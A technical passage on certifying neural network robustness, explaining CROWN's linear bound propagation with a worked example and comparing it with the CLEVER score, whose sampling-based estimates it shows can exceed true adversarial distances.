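This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at one end of the interval: α = 1 if |l| < h, and α = 0 if h < |l|. CROWN therefore uses the line y for a neuron whose input range is mostly positive and the line 0 for one whose range is mostly negative.

Fast-Lin is the special case of CROWN in which both lines have the same slope. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter obtained the same procedure as Fast-Lin for computing layer-wise bounds, starting from the dual of a linear program. LeCates and Wu treat CROWN as equivalent to another method, DeepPoly.

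### Substituting backwards from the output

With the lines in place, CROWN starts at the output and works towards the input. Just before the last layer, the margin has the form

g = Σ wᵢσ(yᵢ) + constant,

where σ is the activation function and yᵢ is the input to neuron i. To bound g from below, each term needs a lower bound of its own. If wᵢ is positive, replacing σ(yᵢ) by its lower line makes the term smaller. If wᵢ is negative, the term shrinks when σ(yᵢ) grows, so the upper line has to take its place. Choosing the line by the sign of the coefficient in this way gives a linear function of the yᵢ that is never greater than g.

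Each yᵢ is in turn a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. Substituting that sum and collecting terms produces an expression of the same form as before, one layer closer to the input. After the same two steps at every layer, what remains is

g(x) ≥ A·x + d for every x in the ball,

with a coefficient vector A and a constant d. The minimum of the right-hand side over the ball is

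A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖_q.

No optimisation solver is necessary, and the formula works for every p-norm with p at least 1.

CROWN's bound is usually tighter than one from interval arithmetic because CROWN collects terms before taking the worst case. If a neuron raises the margin along one path through the network and lowers it along another, the two contributions partly cancel. Interval arithmetic takes the worst case separately on each path. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the backward pass to backpropagation, which moves through the network in the same direction but carries derivatives instead of linear bounds.

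### Why the bound needs no sampling

The soundness of the bound is proved by induction over the layers. The first layer's ranges contain every value its neurons can take, because they come from an exact formula. If the ranges are valid up to some layer, the lines drawn over them bound the activations at every input in the ball. To get a lower bound, CROWN replaces each activation with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This never raises the value of the expression, and substituting one layer's weights into the next leaves the value unchanged. The resulting linear function never exceeds the true value in the ball, so its minimum there is a valid lower bound. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives upper bounds, so the next layer's ranges are also valid.

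CROWN computes its bound from only the weights, the biases, x₀ and ε. Its inequalities hold for every input in the ball, so the proof does not depend on which inputs anyone has tried. CLEVER, by contrast, has to search the ball for the steepest slope. A poorly chosen relaxation slope or a wide range makes CROWN's bound smaller but cannot make it false. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but Luna and similar tools round their numbers.

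The calculation so far assumes a fixed radius ε. The ranges depend on ε, and so do the lines, the coefficients and the constant, so there is no simple formula for the radius at which the bound reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues find it by bisection. Ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 locate the radius to within 0.001. The search cannot produce a false certificate, because a positive bound at any radius is enough to certify that radius. As with CLEVER, the untargeted bound is the smallest of the radii found for the rival classes.

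### The example network at radius 2

On the example network, the altered input is (u, 1 + v), and the first-layer neurons receive a₁ = 1 + 2u + v and a₂ = 4 − 3u + 4v. With u and v between −2 and 2, a₁ ranges from −5 to 7 and a₂ from −10 to 18. Their ReLU outputs, z₁ and z₂, therefore lie between 0 and 7 and between 0 and 18, respectively. The second-layer neurons receive b₁ = 4z₁ − 2z₂ and b₂ = 2z₁ + z₂. By interval arithmetic, b₁ lies between −36 and 28 and b₂ between 0 and 32, so the neuron receiving b₂ is stable and the other three are unstable.

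Propagating intervals to the output gives a lower bound on f of −2·28 + 0 = −56. No input reaches this bound, because it combines b₁ = 28, which requires z₁ = 7, with b₂ = 0, which requires z₁ = 0. The true minimum of f is −33, at the input (2, 1.5).

Marzari and colleagues carry out the CROWN calculation with these interval ranges and with all lower slopes set to 0. Since b₂ is never negative, f = −2·max(b₁, 0) + b₂. The coefficient of the ReLU is negative, so it needs the upper line, 28(b₁ + 36)/64 = 0.4375b₁ + 15.75. This gives

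f ≥ −0.875b₁ + b₂ − 31.5.

Substituting the second-layer weights gives

f ≥ −1.5z₁ + 2.75z₂ − 31.5.

The coefficient of z₁ shows the cancellation at work, as it is the sum of −3.5 by way of b₁ and 2 by way of b₂. Because it is negative, z₁ needs its chord, 7(a₁ + 5)/12. The coefficient of z₂ is positive, so z₂ needs its lower line, αa₂. The bound becomes

f ≥ −0.875a₁ + 2.75αa₂ − 35.875.

With α = 0, the a₂ term disappears. Substituting a₁ = 1 + 2u + v leaves

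f ≥ −36.75 − 1.75u − 0.875v.

The coefficients have 1-norm 2.625, so the minimum over the ball is −36.75 − 2·2.625 = −42. This is much closer to −33 than the interval bound of −56 is.

The adaptive rule does worse. The range of a₂ runs from −10 to 18, so h exceeds |l| and the rule sets α = 1. The bound is then

f ≥ −25.75 − 10u + 10.125v,

whose minimum is −25.75 − 2·20.125 = −66. Fast-Lin's slope, 18/28, gives about −56.2. The areas between the lines are 252 for α = 0, 180 for Fast-Lin's slope and 140 for α = 1, so on this network the bound gets worse as the area shrinks.

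This happens because the area rule weighs all values of a₂ equally, although only the error at the linear function's minimum affects the bound. With α = 1, the minimum is at the corner u = 2, v = −2, where a₂ = −10. The ReLU outputs 0 there, but the lower line has the value −10, and multiplying this error by 2.75 lowers the bound by 27.5. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, note more generally that relaxations with minimum area are optimal only for the single neuron and may not give the tightest bound on the output. Later versions of CROWN therefore optimise the slopes for the output bound. Here, a slope of about 0.08 would raise the bound to −40.7.

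The value −66 is also below the −56 from plain interval arithmetic, so backward substitution does not always give the tighter bound. Both are valid lower bounds, so a verifier that computes both can keep the larger one.

### The certified radius of the example network

None of these bounds certifies robustness at radius 2, where the network is not robust. Finding the certified radius requires much smaller balls, where CROWN does very well if it computes its own hidden ranges.

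Up to ε = 1/3, both first-layer neurons stay on. The backward pass then recovers the exact expressions b₁ = −4 + 14u − 4v and b₂ = 6 + u + 6v, and the exact range of b₁, from −4 − 18ε to −4 + 18ε. Only b₁ can be unstable. For ε between about 0.24 and 1/3, CROWN's lower bound on f works out to

14 − 41ε,

which from ε = 4/17, or about 0.235, is also the true minimum. There is no loss because the worst input, u = ε and v = −ε, puts b₁ at the upper end of its range, where the chord touches the ReLU.

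Beyond ε = 1/3, a₁ can become slightly negative, and CROWN has to relax it as well. Its chord raises the upper limit for b₁ a little above the true value. The adaptive rule gives a₁ the lower slope 1, because its range is almost entirely positive. The bound on f is now

6 − 5ε − 72sε, where s = (33ε − 8)/(60ε − 2)

is the slope of the chord over b₁. This reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.3403, compared with a minimum distortion of 14/41 ≈ 0.3415. CROWN's certified radius is thus within 0.4% of the exact one.

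| Method | Lower bound on f at radius 2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | −33 | 0.3415 |
| CROWN, lower slopes 0 | −42 | 0.3333 |
| CROWN, Fast-Lin's slopes | −56.2 | 0.3402 |
| CROWN, adaptive slopes | −66 | 0.3403 |
| Interval arithmetic | −56 | 0.2154 |

The CROWN bounds at radius 2 use interval ranges for the hidden layers, as in Marzari and colleagues' calculation, while the certified radii use CROWN's own ranges. The slopes rank in opposite order in the two columns. With slope 0, the bound turns negative as soon as a₁ becomes unstable, because the constant line 0 ignores the output of a neuron that is active almost everywhere in the ball. No fixed rule for choosing the slope is best in both columns, even on a network with four hidden neurons.

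The hidden ranges matter more than the slopes. With interval ranges for the second layer, the upper bound on b₁ rises from −4 + 18ε to −4 + 26ε, and the certified radius falls to 0.261. This is still larger than the radius from pure interval arithmetic and the 0.222 that CLEVER's theorem gives with the true Lipschitz constant and the best choice of R. CROWN comes close to the exact distance here because only two neurons are unstable at the relevant radius. On deep trained networks, thousands of neurons can be unstable and the gap is far larger.

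### Tanh, sigmoid and other activations

Fast-Lin works only for ReLU networks. The backward pass uses only the two lines that bound the activation function, so CROWN can handle any activation function for which those lines can be found.

Tanh and the sigmoid are both S-shaped, bending upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If a neuron's input range is entirely positive, the chord between the ends of the curve over that range lies below the curve, and any tangent within the range lies above it. If the range is entirely negative, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. If the range includes zero, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point d on the positive side. The lower line passes through the right end and is tangent to the curve on the negative side. If the point of tangency would fall outside the range,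 CROWN uses the chord instead.

No closed formula gives d, but a binary search finds it quickly. For tanh on the range from −1 to 1, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and has slope 0.82. By symmetry, the lower line touches the curve at about −0.46 with the same slope.

Kern and colleagues use the same construction for each function. They fix a slope m and shift the line mx upward by the largest value of σ(x) − mx on the range, which gives a valid upper line for any slope. A downward shift gives the lower line. For tanh, the largest value occurs either at an end of the range or where the curve has slope m, which is where tanh x = ±√(1 − m), so only a few points need checking. The method also covers GELU and Swish, two activation functions common in language models. It needs 154 lines of code for a set of functions that takes 1,340 lines in the existing CROWN software.

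The same principle extends to operations with several inputs. If x is at least p and y is at least q, then (x − p)(y − q) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≥ qx + py − pq,

a linear lower bound on a product. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) generalised the backward pass from ordinary layered networks to any computation made up of such operations. According to Li and colleagues, the current software handles division, trigonometric functions and softmax, among others, and can represent residual networks and transformers.

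### Quadratic bounds

Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces some of the lines with parabolas, which can follow an activation function more closely. For an unstable ReLU, one such lower bound is y(y − l)/(h − l), which meets the ReLU at l, 0 and h and lies below it between those points.

This variant makes the minimisation harder because, after substitution, the bound on the margin is a quadratic function of the outputs of an earlier layer. In general, such a function can have many local minima, and finding the lowest would be hard. The variant avoids this by using upward-bending parabolas for lower bounds and straight lines for upper bounds. Every quadratic term in the lower bound on the margin then has a non-negative coefficient, so the function is convex and any local minimum is the global one. Projected gradient descent, which takes steps downhill and moves back into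 the permitted set whenever it leaves it, usually converges within a few iterations.

For a network with one hidden layer, the minimisation is over the input ball itself, but for deeper networks it is over the ranges of a hidden layer's outputs, which ignores how those outputs depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues report results for the quadratic variant only on small two-layer networks, where its certified bounds were among the largest of the methods compared.

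### What the calculation costs

For m layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations at each radius. The final backward pass for a single margin takes only about mn² operations, because it multiplies one row of coefficients by each weight matrix in turn. Li and colleagues compare the computation this pass requires to that of an ordinary gradient.

Most of CROWN's computation goes into finding the ranges of the hidden neurons. Bounding all n neurons of a layer requires n rows of coefficients, and multiplying them by one n × n weight matrix takes about n³ operations. The pass for layer k goes through k matrices, so it takes about kn³ operations, and the total over all m layers grows as m²n³. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the number of operations by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. Bisection repeats the whole calculation for each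 radius it tries.

The matrix products run well on graphics processors. In LeCates and Wu's tests, Luna took 13 seconds on average on one A100 graphics card for CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. That time is for a single radius but includes 20 rounds of slope optimisation.

### Gains over Fast-Lin in 2018

To measure what the adaptive slopes add, Zhang and colleagues reused the ReLU networks, 100 test images and randomly chosen target classes from the Fast-Lin paper. They write 4×[1024] for a network of four layers with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. All times are per image on a single 2.0 GHz processor core.

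| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin bound | CROWN bound | Gain | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 1-norm | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 1.8 s | 3.5 s |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 2-norm | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | max norm | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 1-norm | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 13.2 s | 22.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 2-norm | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 12.6 s | 21.8 s |
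| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | max norm | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, probably mostly because Fast-Lin uses parallel lines. When both lines have the same slope, the upper and lower bounds share their coefficients and differ only in the constant, so a single backward pass gives both. CROWN's slopes depend on the sign of each coefficient, so it has to compute separate coefficients for the upper and lower bounds.

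The gain grew with depth, from between 7% and 10% on a two-layer MNIST network to about 15% to 17% on a three-layer one and as much as 28% on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Tighter ranges in early layers may explain this, since they would leave fewer unstable neurons and narrower ranges in later layers. The area rule can fail badly, as the example network shows, but on these networks it improved the average bound in every norm and for every choice of target class.

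Even with the 26% gain, the certified max-norm distance on the seven-layer network is only 0.00169. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The result alone doesn't show whether the distance is small because the network is fragile or because the bound is loose.

The Fast-Lin paper also contains Fast-Lip, a certified counterpart to CLEVER. Fast-Lip uses the neuron ranges to determine which neurons can switch on or off, bounds each entry of the gradient over all the remaining on/off patterns, and puts the norm of those bounds into the margin-over-Lipschitz theorem. On the two-layer MNIST network, it certified an average 1-norm distance of 5.10 for random targets, more than CROWN's 4.18. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in the max norm, it certified only 0.00008, about a twentieth of CROWN's bound. Fast-Lip's bound gets looser as the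 network gets deeper because it takes the worst case separately for each gradient entry at each layer.

In experiments, CROWN needed little extra time to handle activation functions other than ReLU. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, the 2-norm bound took 72 seconds with ReLU, 84 with tanh and 83 with arctan. The average certified distance was 0.052 with ReLU and 0.025 with both tanh and arctan. Each activation function required a separately trained network, so the lower distances for tanh and arctan may reflect less robust networks, looser relaxations or both.

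## Why a CLEVER score can exceed the true distance

The largest gradient norm in a sample never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant L, so dividing the margin by that norm gives a number at or above margin/L, the bound that the theorem guarantees. Taking more samples lowers the number towards this bound but never below it, so the number can still exceed the true distance.

The reverse Weibull fit is an attempt to correct this. Its end-point a is at least as large as the largest sampled norm, because the fitted distribution assigns zero probability to values above the end-point. Using a instead of the largest sampled norm can therefore lower the score but not raise it. But the end-point can still be smaller than L, and CLEVER does not bound the difference. When it is smaller, the score is above the theorem's bound and has no guarantee.

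Such a score may still be below the minimum distortion r₀, because the theorem's bound is usually smaller than r₀. On the example network with two inputs, the theorem gives 6/41 at radius 2, while r₀ is 14/41, or about 0.341. Even if a sample missed the slope of 41 but included the next steepest, 18, the score would be 6/18, or about 0.333, still just below r₀. The score exceeds r₀ only when underestimating L raises it by more than the gap between the theorem's bound and r₀.

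### Scores above the distances that attacks found

The CLEVER paper's tables contain such cases. Weng and colleagues compared targeted 2-norm scores with the Carlini–Wagner attack on eleven networks, using three choices of target class for each. In five of these 33 comparisons, the average score was larger than the average attack distance. The untargeted averages were all below the attack distances.

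| Network | Target class | Carlini–Wagner, 2-norm | CLEVER, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

No valid lower bound can exceed an attack distance. Both averages cover the same images, so if the average score is larger, the score for at least one image exceeds its attack distance and is not a valid lower bound. In the max norm, the average score is larger in only one of the 33 comparisons, again for the CIFAR network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class, where the score averages 0.014 and the I-FGSM distance averages 0.013.

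The theorem's slack probably explains the difference between the norms. Max-norm scores are usually a much smaller fraction of the attack distances than 2-norm scores are, so a max-norm estimate of L can be several times too small before the score exceeds the attack distance. The untargeted score is the smallest of nine targeted scores, so an overestimate for one class doesn't make it too high if another class has a low enough score.

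For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues also counted the images whose score exceeded the distance found by an attack. On Inception-v3, the 2-norm score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance for 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, 23% when it was a random class and 15% when it was the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so for at most 4%. The true error rates may be higher, because the attack does not always find the closest adversarial example. No score exceeded the 2-norm distances from I-FGSM, but this was a much weaker test because those distances were roughly three to nine times as long.

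Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. They also take the small gap between score and attack distance on most other images as a sign that the Carlini–Wagner attack is nearly optimal. That inference depends on the score being a valid lower bound, since an overestimated score would also narrow the gap.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not reliably identify scores that are too high. The MNIST network with the bounded ReLU failed the most tests, which is consistent with its high scores. But the two networks with one hidden layer passed for every image, in both norms and for all three targets, even though the average score of the CIFAR one is more than twice the attack distance.

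### A ramp that half a million samples miss

A network with a single input shows how large the error can be. Let x₀ = 0, R = 5 and

g(x) = 1 − 0.1x − [max(k(x − 0.5), 0) − max(k(x − 0.5) − 2, 0)], with k = 2,000,000.

Up to x = 0.5, both ReLU neurons are off and the margin falls gently from 1 to 0.95. At that point the first neuron turns on, and the margin drops by 2 over a distance of one millionth. The second neuron then cancels any further change from the first, so the gentle slope resumes with the margin below −1. The margin crosses zero at x ≈ 0.5000005, which is the minimum distortion.

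CLEVER samples its points from the interval between −5 and 5, which has length 10. The steep part takes up one ten-millionth of that interval, so there is about a 95% chance that all 512,000 points miss it. If they do, every sampled gradient norm is 0.1, and so is the estimate of L. The quotient 1/0.1 = 10 then exceeds R = 5, so the score is capped at 5, which is ten times the true distance.

In the other 5% of runs, at least one point lands on the ramp. The end-point is then at least 2,000,000 and the score at most 0.0000005, a million times too small. Scores from two runs on the same input can therefore differ by a factor of ten million. Weng and colleagues suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing, but this would probably not help, because the score would most likely stay at 5.

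CROWN certifies a radius of 0.5 for this network. At any radius up to 0.5, the ranges of both neurons show that they are off throughout the ball, so the margin is exactly 1 − 0.1x. The steepness of the ramp doesn't affect this calculation, because CROWN only has to find where the ramp begins.

In this example, about 45% of the sampled points lie beyond the ramp, where the margin is negative. CLEVER has to run the network at each point to get the gradient, but it uses only the gradient. Checking the sign of the margin as well would show, with almost no extra computation, that the score is too high.

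### Steep regions in high dimension

The ramp needs an enormous weight because a single-input interval is easy to sample. With thousands of inputs, ordinary weights are enough. Take a 2-norm ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR image with 3,072 coordinates, and let t be the distance that an input has moved from x₀ along one fixed direction. Suppose the margin is

g = 1 − 0.1t − 10·max(t − 0.5, 0).

The slope is 0.1 for t below 0.5 and 10.1 above it, so the margin reaches zero at t = 6/10.1, or about 0.594. If the input were a single number, 45% of the ball would lie in the steep region, and one of the first few samples would land there.

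In 3,072 dimensions, a random point's displacement is spread over so many directions that very little of it lies along any one. The standard deviation of t is only about 0.09, although t can be as large as 5. Only about one point in 70 million reaches t = 0.5, which is more than five standard deviations from the mean. The probability that all 512,000 samples miss the steep region is above 99%, and the score is again 5, more than eight times the true distance. Checking the margins doesn't help this time, because points with a negative margin are even rarer. CROWN certifies 0.594, since its chord touches the ReLU at the worst input in the ball.

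The gradient points along t everywhere, so an attack would also find the right direction here if it started in the steep region or followed the gentle slope far enough. Random sampling does not use the gradient's direction and covers the ball evenly, although the inputs that matter for robustness lie in only a few directions.

A smaller ball makes the problem worse because the standard deviation of t shrinks with R while the steep region still begins at 0.5. With R = 50, about 29% of the points would be in the steep region and the score would be a valid 0.099. On a real network, however, a ball that large would also include slopes that are irrelevant to nearby inputs.

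### What the extreme value theorem requires

CLEVER's extrapolation from the batch maxima is meant to make up for such gaps in the sample. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem justifies this extrapolation only if the rescaled maxima have a limiting distribution that is not a single point, and ReLU networks do not meet this condition.

A ReLU network has a constant gradient wherever its on/off pattern stays the same, and it has finitely many patterns. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that for a network with one hidden layer of U neurons and d inputs, the gradient norm takes at most

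C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

different values, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of U. Three neurons and two inputs allow at most seven. The same reasoning gives a finite number for deeper networks.

Suppose the activation pattern with the largest gradient norm, L, occupies a share p of the ball. A batch of n points includes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which tends to 1 as n grows. The batch maximum therefore converges to L, and no rescaling turns this into a reverse Weibull distribution. The limit theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, which the CLEVER paper describes in its appendix.

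This matters less in practice than it may seem. Even twenty hidden neurons, with at least twenty inputs, allow about a million patterns, so the distribution of the norms can look continuous in a batch of only 1,024 points. The reverse Weibull curve may then fit well even though no theorem supports it. But the fit can only extend a trend in the sampled slopes. If p is one in a thousand, the 512,000 points include the steepest pattern hundreds of times and extrapolation is unnecessary. If p is one in ten million, the points probably don't include it, and the fitted end-point is right only if the trend in the sampled slopes happens to end at L. In both examples above, all the sampled slopes were 0.1, so there was no trend to extend to a steeper one.

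For smooth activations such as softplus, the gradient norm varies continuously and the theorem can apply, but the end-point is hard to estimate for a different reason. If the norm has a single smooth peak inside the ball, it falls off quadratically around that peak. The points whose norm is within s of L then form a small ellipsoid whose width grows as √s and whose volume grows as s^(d/2), so the shape parameter c is d/2, or 1,536 for a CIFAR image.

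With a shape of 1,536, L lies about 1,200 standard deviations above a typical batch maximum. Reverse Weibull curves with shapes of 100 and 1,000 are nearly indistinguishable in a sample of 500 maxima, but for the same spread, the end-point is ten times as far away when the shape is 1,000. Batches of 1,024 points are also far too small for the maxima to approach the limiting distribution in so many dimensions. The difficulty is smaller if the norm varies along only a few directions. The example still shows how a network can pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for every image and have a badly wrong estimated end-point, because the test compares the curves where the maxima lie, and the end-point may be far beyond them.

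### Goodfellow's staircase

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argued that gradient masking can mislead CLEVER, just as it misleads the attacks CLEVER was supposed to replace. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients uninformative without making the model robust. Attacks that follow gradients then fail to find adversarial examples that exist, and the model looks robust. CLEVER also depends on gradients, so masking can cause it to overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

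Goodfellow's example starts with an ordinary, undefended network and puts a rounding step in front of it. The step replaces each input value x with

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps per unit. With c = 255, this merely reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network works as before and adversarial examples still exist. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point lands on a jump with probability zero. All sampled gradients are therefore zero, and the score takes its maximum value, R.

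A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz continuous, and narrowing the ramps makes the probability of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small. The single-input example above has one such ramp, built from two ReLUs.

Masking can also arise by accident. If a sigmoid neuron saturates, its gradient may be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Goodfellow's main practical concern is that a tester who obtains a high CLEVER score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients are uninformative. The abstract makes the more general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound."

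Some defences in use at the time relied on staircases. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined eight defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on uninformative gradients. One of them, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. An attack designed for such inputs left a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding at 50% accuracy when it could change each pixel by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with the same limit and to 1% with a limit about half as large.

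They did this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the network unchanged, including the staircase. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces the staircase with a smooth function that has nearly the same values. When the defence returns something close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity, so the attacker uses the gradient of the undefended network at the transformed image.

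### The reply and how far it reaches

Weng and colleagues replied in their October 2018 follow-up that BPDA can "safely" remove Goodfellow's concerns. They describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for designers who know every step of their network's processing. A designer who has added a rounding step can therefore use the substitute gradient for that step.

They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 points. One version of the network reduced each color channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG at quality 75. The table gives the average 2-norm scores, computed with BPDA for these two versions.

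| Input transformation | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

On the same images, the Carlini–Wagner attack found average distances of 0.206, 0.528 and 0.661. Without the substitute gradient, the version with reduced bit depth would have had zero gradients and scores equal to R. With it, the scores were 19% to 28% lower than the original network's, so neither transformation made the network falsely appear robust. The reply is convincing for masking layers that the tester knows about and can replace.

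The theorem would not guarantee a score computed with the substitute gradient, even if the sampling found that gradient's true maximum. Reducing a channel to 3 bits sets the lowest five bits of each value to zero, so raising a pixel from 31 to 32 raises the network's input from 0 to 32. The theorem requires a finite Lipschitz constant, and the network with the rounding step has none because of such jumps. The substitute gradient treats the rounding as the identity, so it leaves out this jump.

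The follow-up deals less well with accidental masking. Weng and colleagues note that CLEVER uses the class scores rather than the output probabilities, which avoids saturation in the final softmax. Sigmoid neurons in hidden layers can still saturate. They also attribute the numerical problems to black-box testing, in which the tester estimates gradients from small differences in the output. But Goodfellow does not assume this setting. Backpropagation through a rounding step also gives a zero gradient, which is why Weng and colleagues need a substitute gradient.

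The substitute gradient cannot help with the two examples earlier in this section. They contain only ReLUs and linear terms, so there is no masking layer to replace, and backpropagation gives the correct gradient at every sampled point. The estimate of L is wrong because the sample contains no point from the steep region, and the reply offers no way to rule this out.

### Estimates checked against exact Lipschitz constants

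These examples are artificial, and a trained network might be much easier to sample. On small networks, one can check this by computing L exactly. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) does so with a method called LipMIP. It represents each ReLU by a 0-or-1 variable, writes both the forward pass and backpropagation as linear constraints on these variables, and uses an integer-programming solver to find the largest gradient norm in the region. The method can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound on L.

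The main test used networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. In max-norm balls of radius 0.1, CLEVER's estimate of L was on average 37% too low. The largest of just 1,000 sampled gradient norms, without extrapolation, was 42% too low, so CLEVER's 512,000 gradients and its fit removed only a small part of the error. On networks with ten inputs and synthetic data, the 1,000-sample maximum was 33% too low, but CLEVER's fit overshot and gave an estimate 28% too high.

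The last column of the following table converts each average error into its effect on the quotient margin/L.

| Networks and region | Input norm | Error in CLEVER's estimate of L | Effect on margin/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ones and sevens, radius 0.1 | max norm | −37% | 59% too high |
| MNIST ones and sevens, radius 0.1 | 1-norm | −38% | 62% too high |
| MNIST ones and sevens, radius 0.2 | 1-norm | −27% | 37% too high |
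| Random weights, 16 inputs, unit cube | 1-norm | −13% | 15% too high |
| Synthetic data, 10 inputs, unit cube | max norm | +28% | 22% too low |

The largest underestimates are on the networks with 784 inputs, as expected if the steepest areas are harder to find in high dimensions, but the networks and regions also differ in other ways. A score 59% above the theorem's bound exceeds r₀ only if that bound is more than 63% of r₀.

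Jordan and Dimakis also tested Fast-Lip, the certified counterpart to CLEVER from the Fast-Lin paper. On the MNIST networks in the max norm, its upper bound on L was 63% too high on average, so margin/L was about 39% too low but still a valid lower bound. Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds, CLEVER 21 seconds and LipMIP 69 seconds. There is little reason to use CLEVER on networks this small. A better estimator with a guarantee is also unlikely to be fast, because Jordan and Dimakis prove, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic problems, that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L in the 1-norm or max norm to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

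LipMIP computes L for the 1-norm and the max norm, but most of CLEVER's known failures are in the 2-norm. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes the exact constant for any p-norm by branch and bound. It first finds which neurons can switch in the region and uses interval arithmetic to bound every entry of the gradient over both states of those neurons. It then splits the region by the state of one of these neurons and computes new bounds for each part. A part where no neuron can switch has a single gradient, whose norm is the exact constant for that part. The search ends when the part with the largest upper bound has no neurons that can switch.

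For a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, LipBaB took 0.2 seconds to compute its first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm, 139.8, and 79 seconds to compute the exact value, 19.5. Bhowmick and colleagues classify CLEVER as a heuristic but do not measure its error, so this comparison still lacks a direct check of CLEVER in the 2-norm.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) compares CLEVER with the paper's own method, lipDT, which repeatedly divides the region into boxes and encloses L in an interval that allows for rounding errors. On ReLU networks with one input and up to 3,000 hidden neurons, CLEVER's estimates of L over the interval from −5 to 5 had an average error of about −1%. Almost all of them were slightly too low, so even in one dimension the fit did not quite remove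 the bias of the sampled maximum.

Zhou and colleagues followed a network with 3,000 neurons through its training. CLEVER estimated L at about 127 at epoch 251 and below 4 at all other epochs. According to lipDT, the true value at epoch 251 was 2.4456. No correctly computed slope can exceed L, so the error almost certainly came from the fit rather than the sample. One possible cause is that a very large shape parameter with a distant end-point fitted the maxima slightly better than a moderate shape parameter did.

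This error would make the score about 52 times too small, which is safe but useless. An implausible estimate is not enough to diagnose a failure, because training is randomised and can produce real jumps in L. Zhou and colleagues needed the validated value to establish that this jump was false.

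## CLEVER and certified bounds measured on the same networks

The Fast-Lin paper compares CLEVER with certified bounds, exact distances and the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same networks. Weng and colleagues ran each method on 100 random MNIST test images, each with a random target class, and averaged the distances. Reluplex supplied the exact distances, but only for the networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues later added CROWN's bound for the 4×[1024] network. All distances are in the max norm.

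| Network | Certified bound | CLEVER | Exact distance | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×[20] | 0.0309 (Fast-Lin) | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3×[20] | 0.0229 (Fast-Lin) | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 4×[1024] | 0.0082 (Fast-Lin), 0.0100 (CROWN) | 0.0793 | not feasible | 0.1303 |

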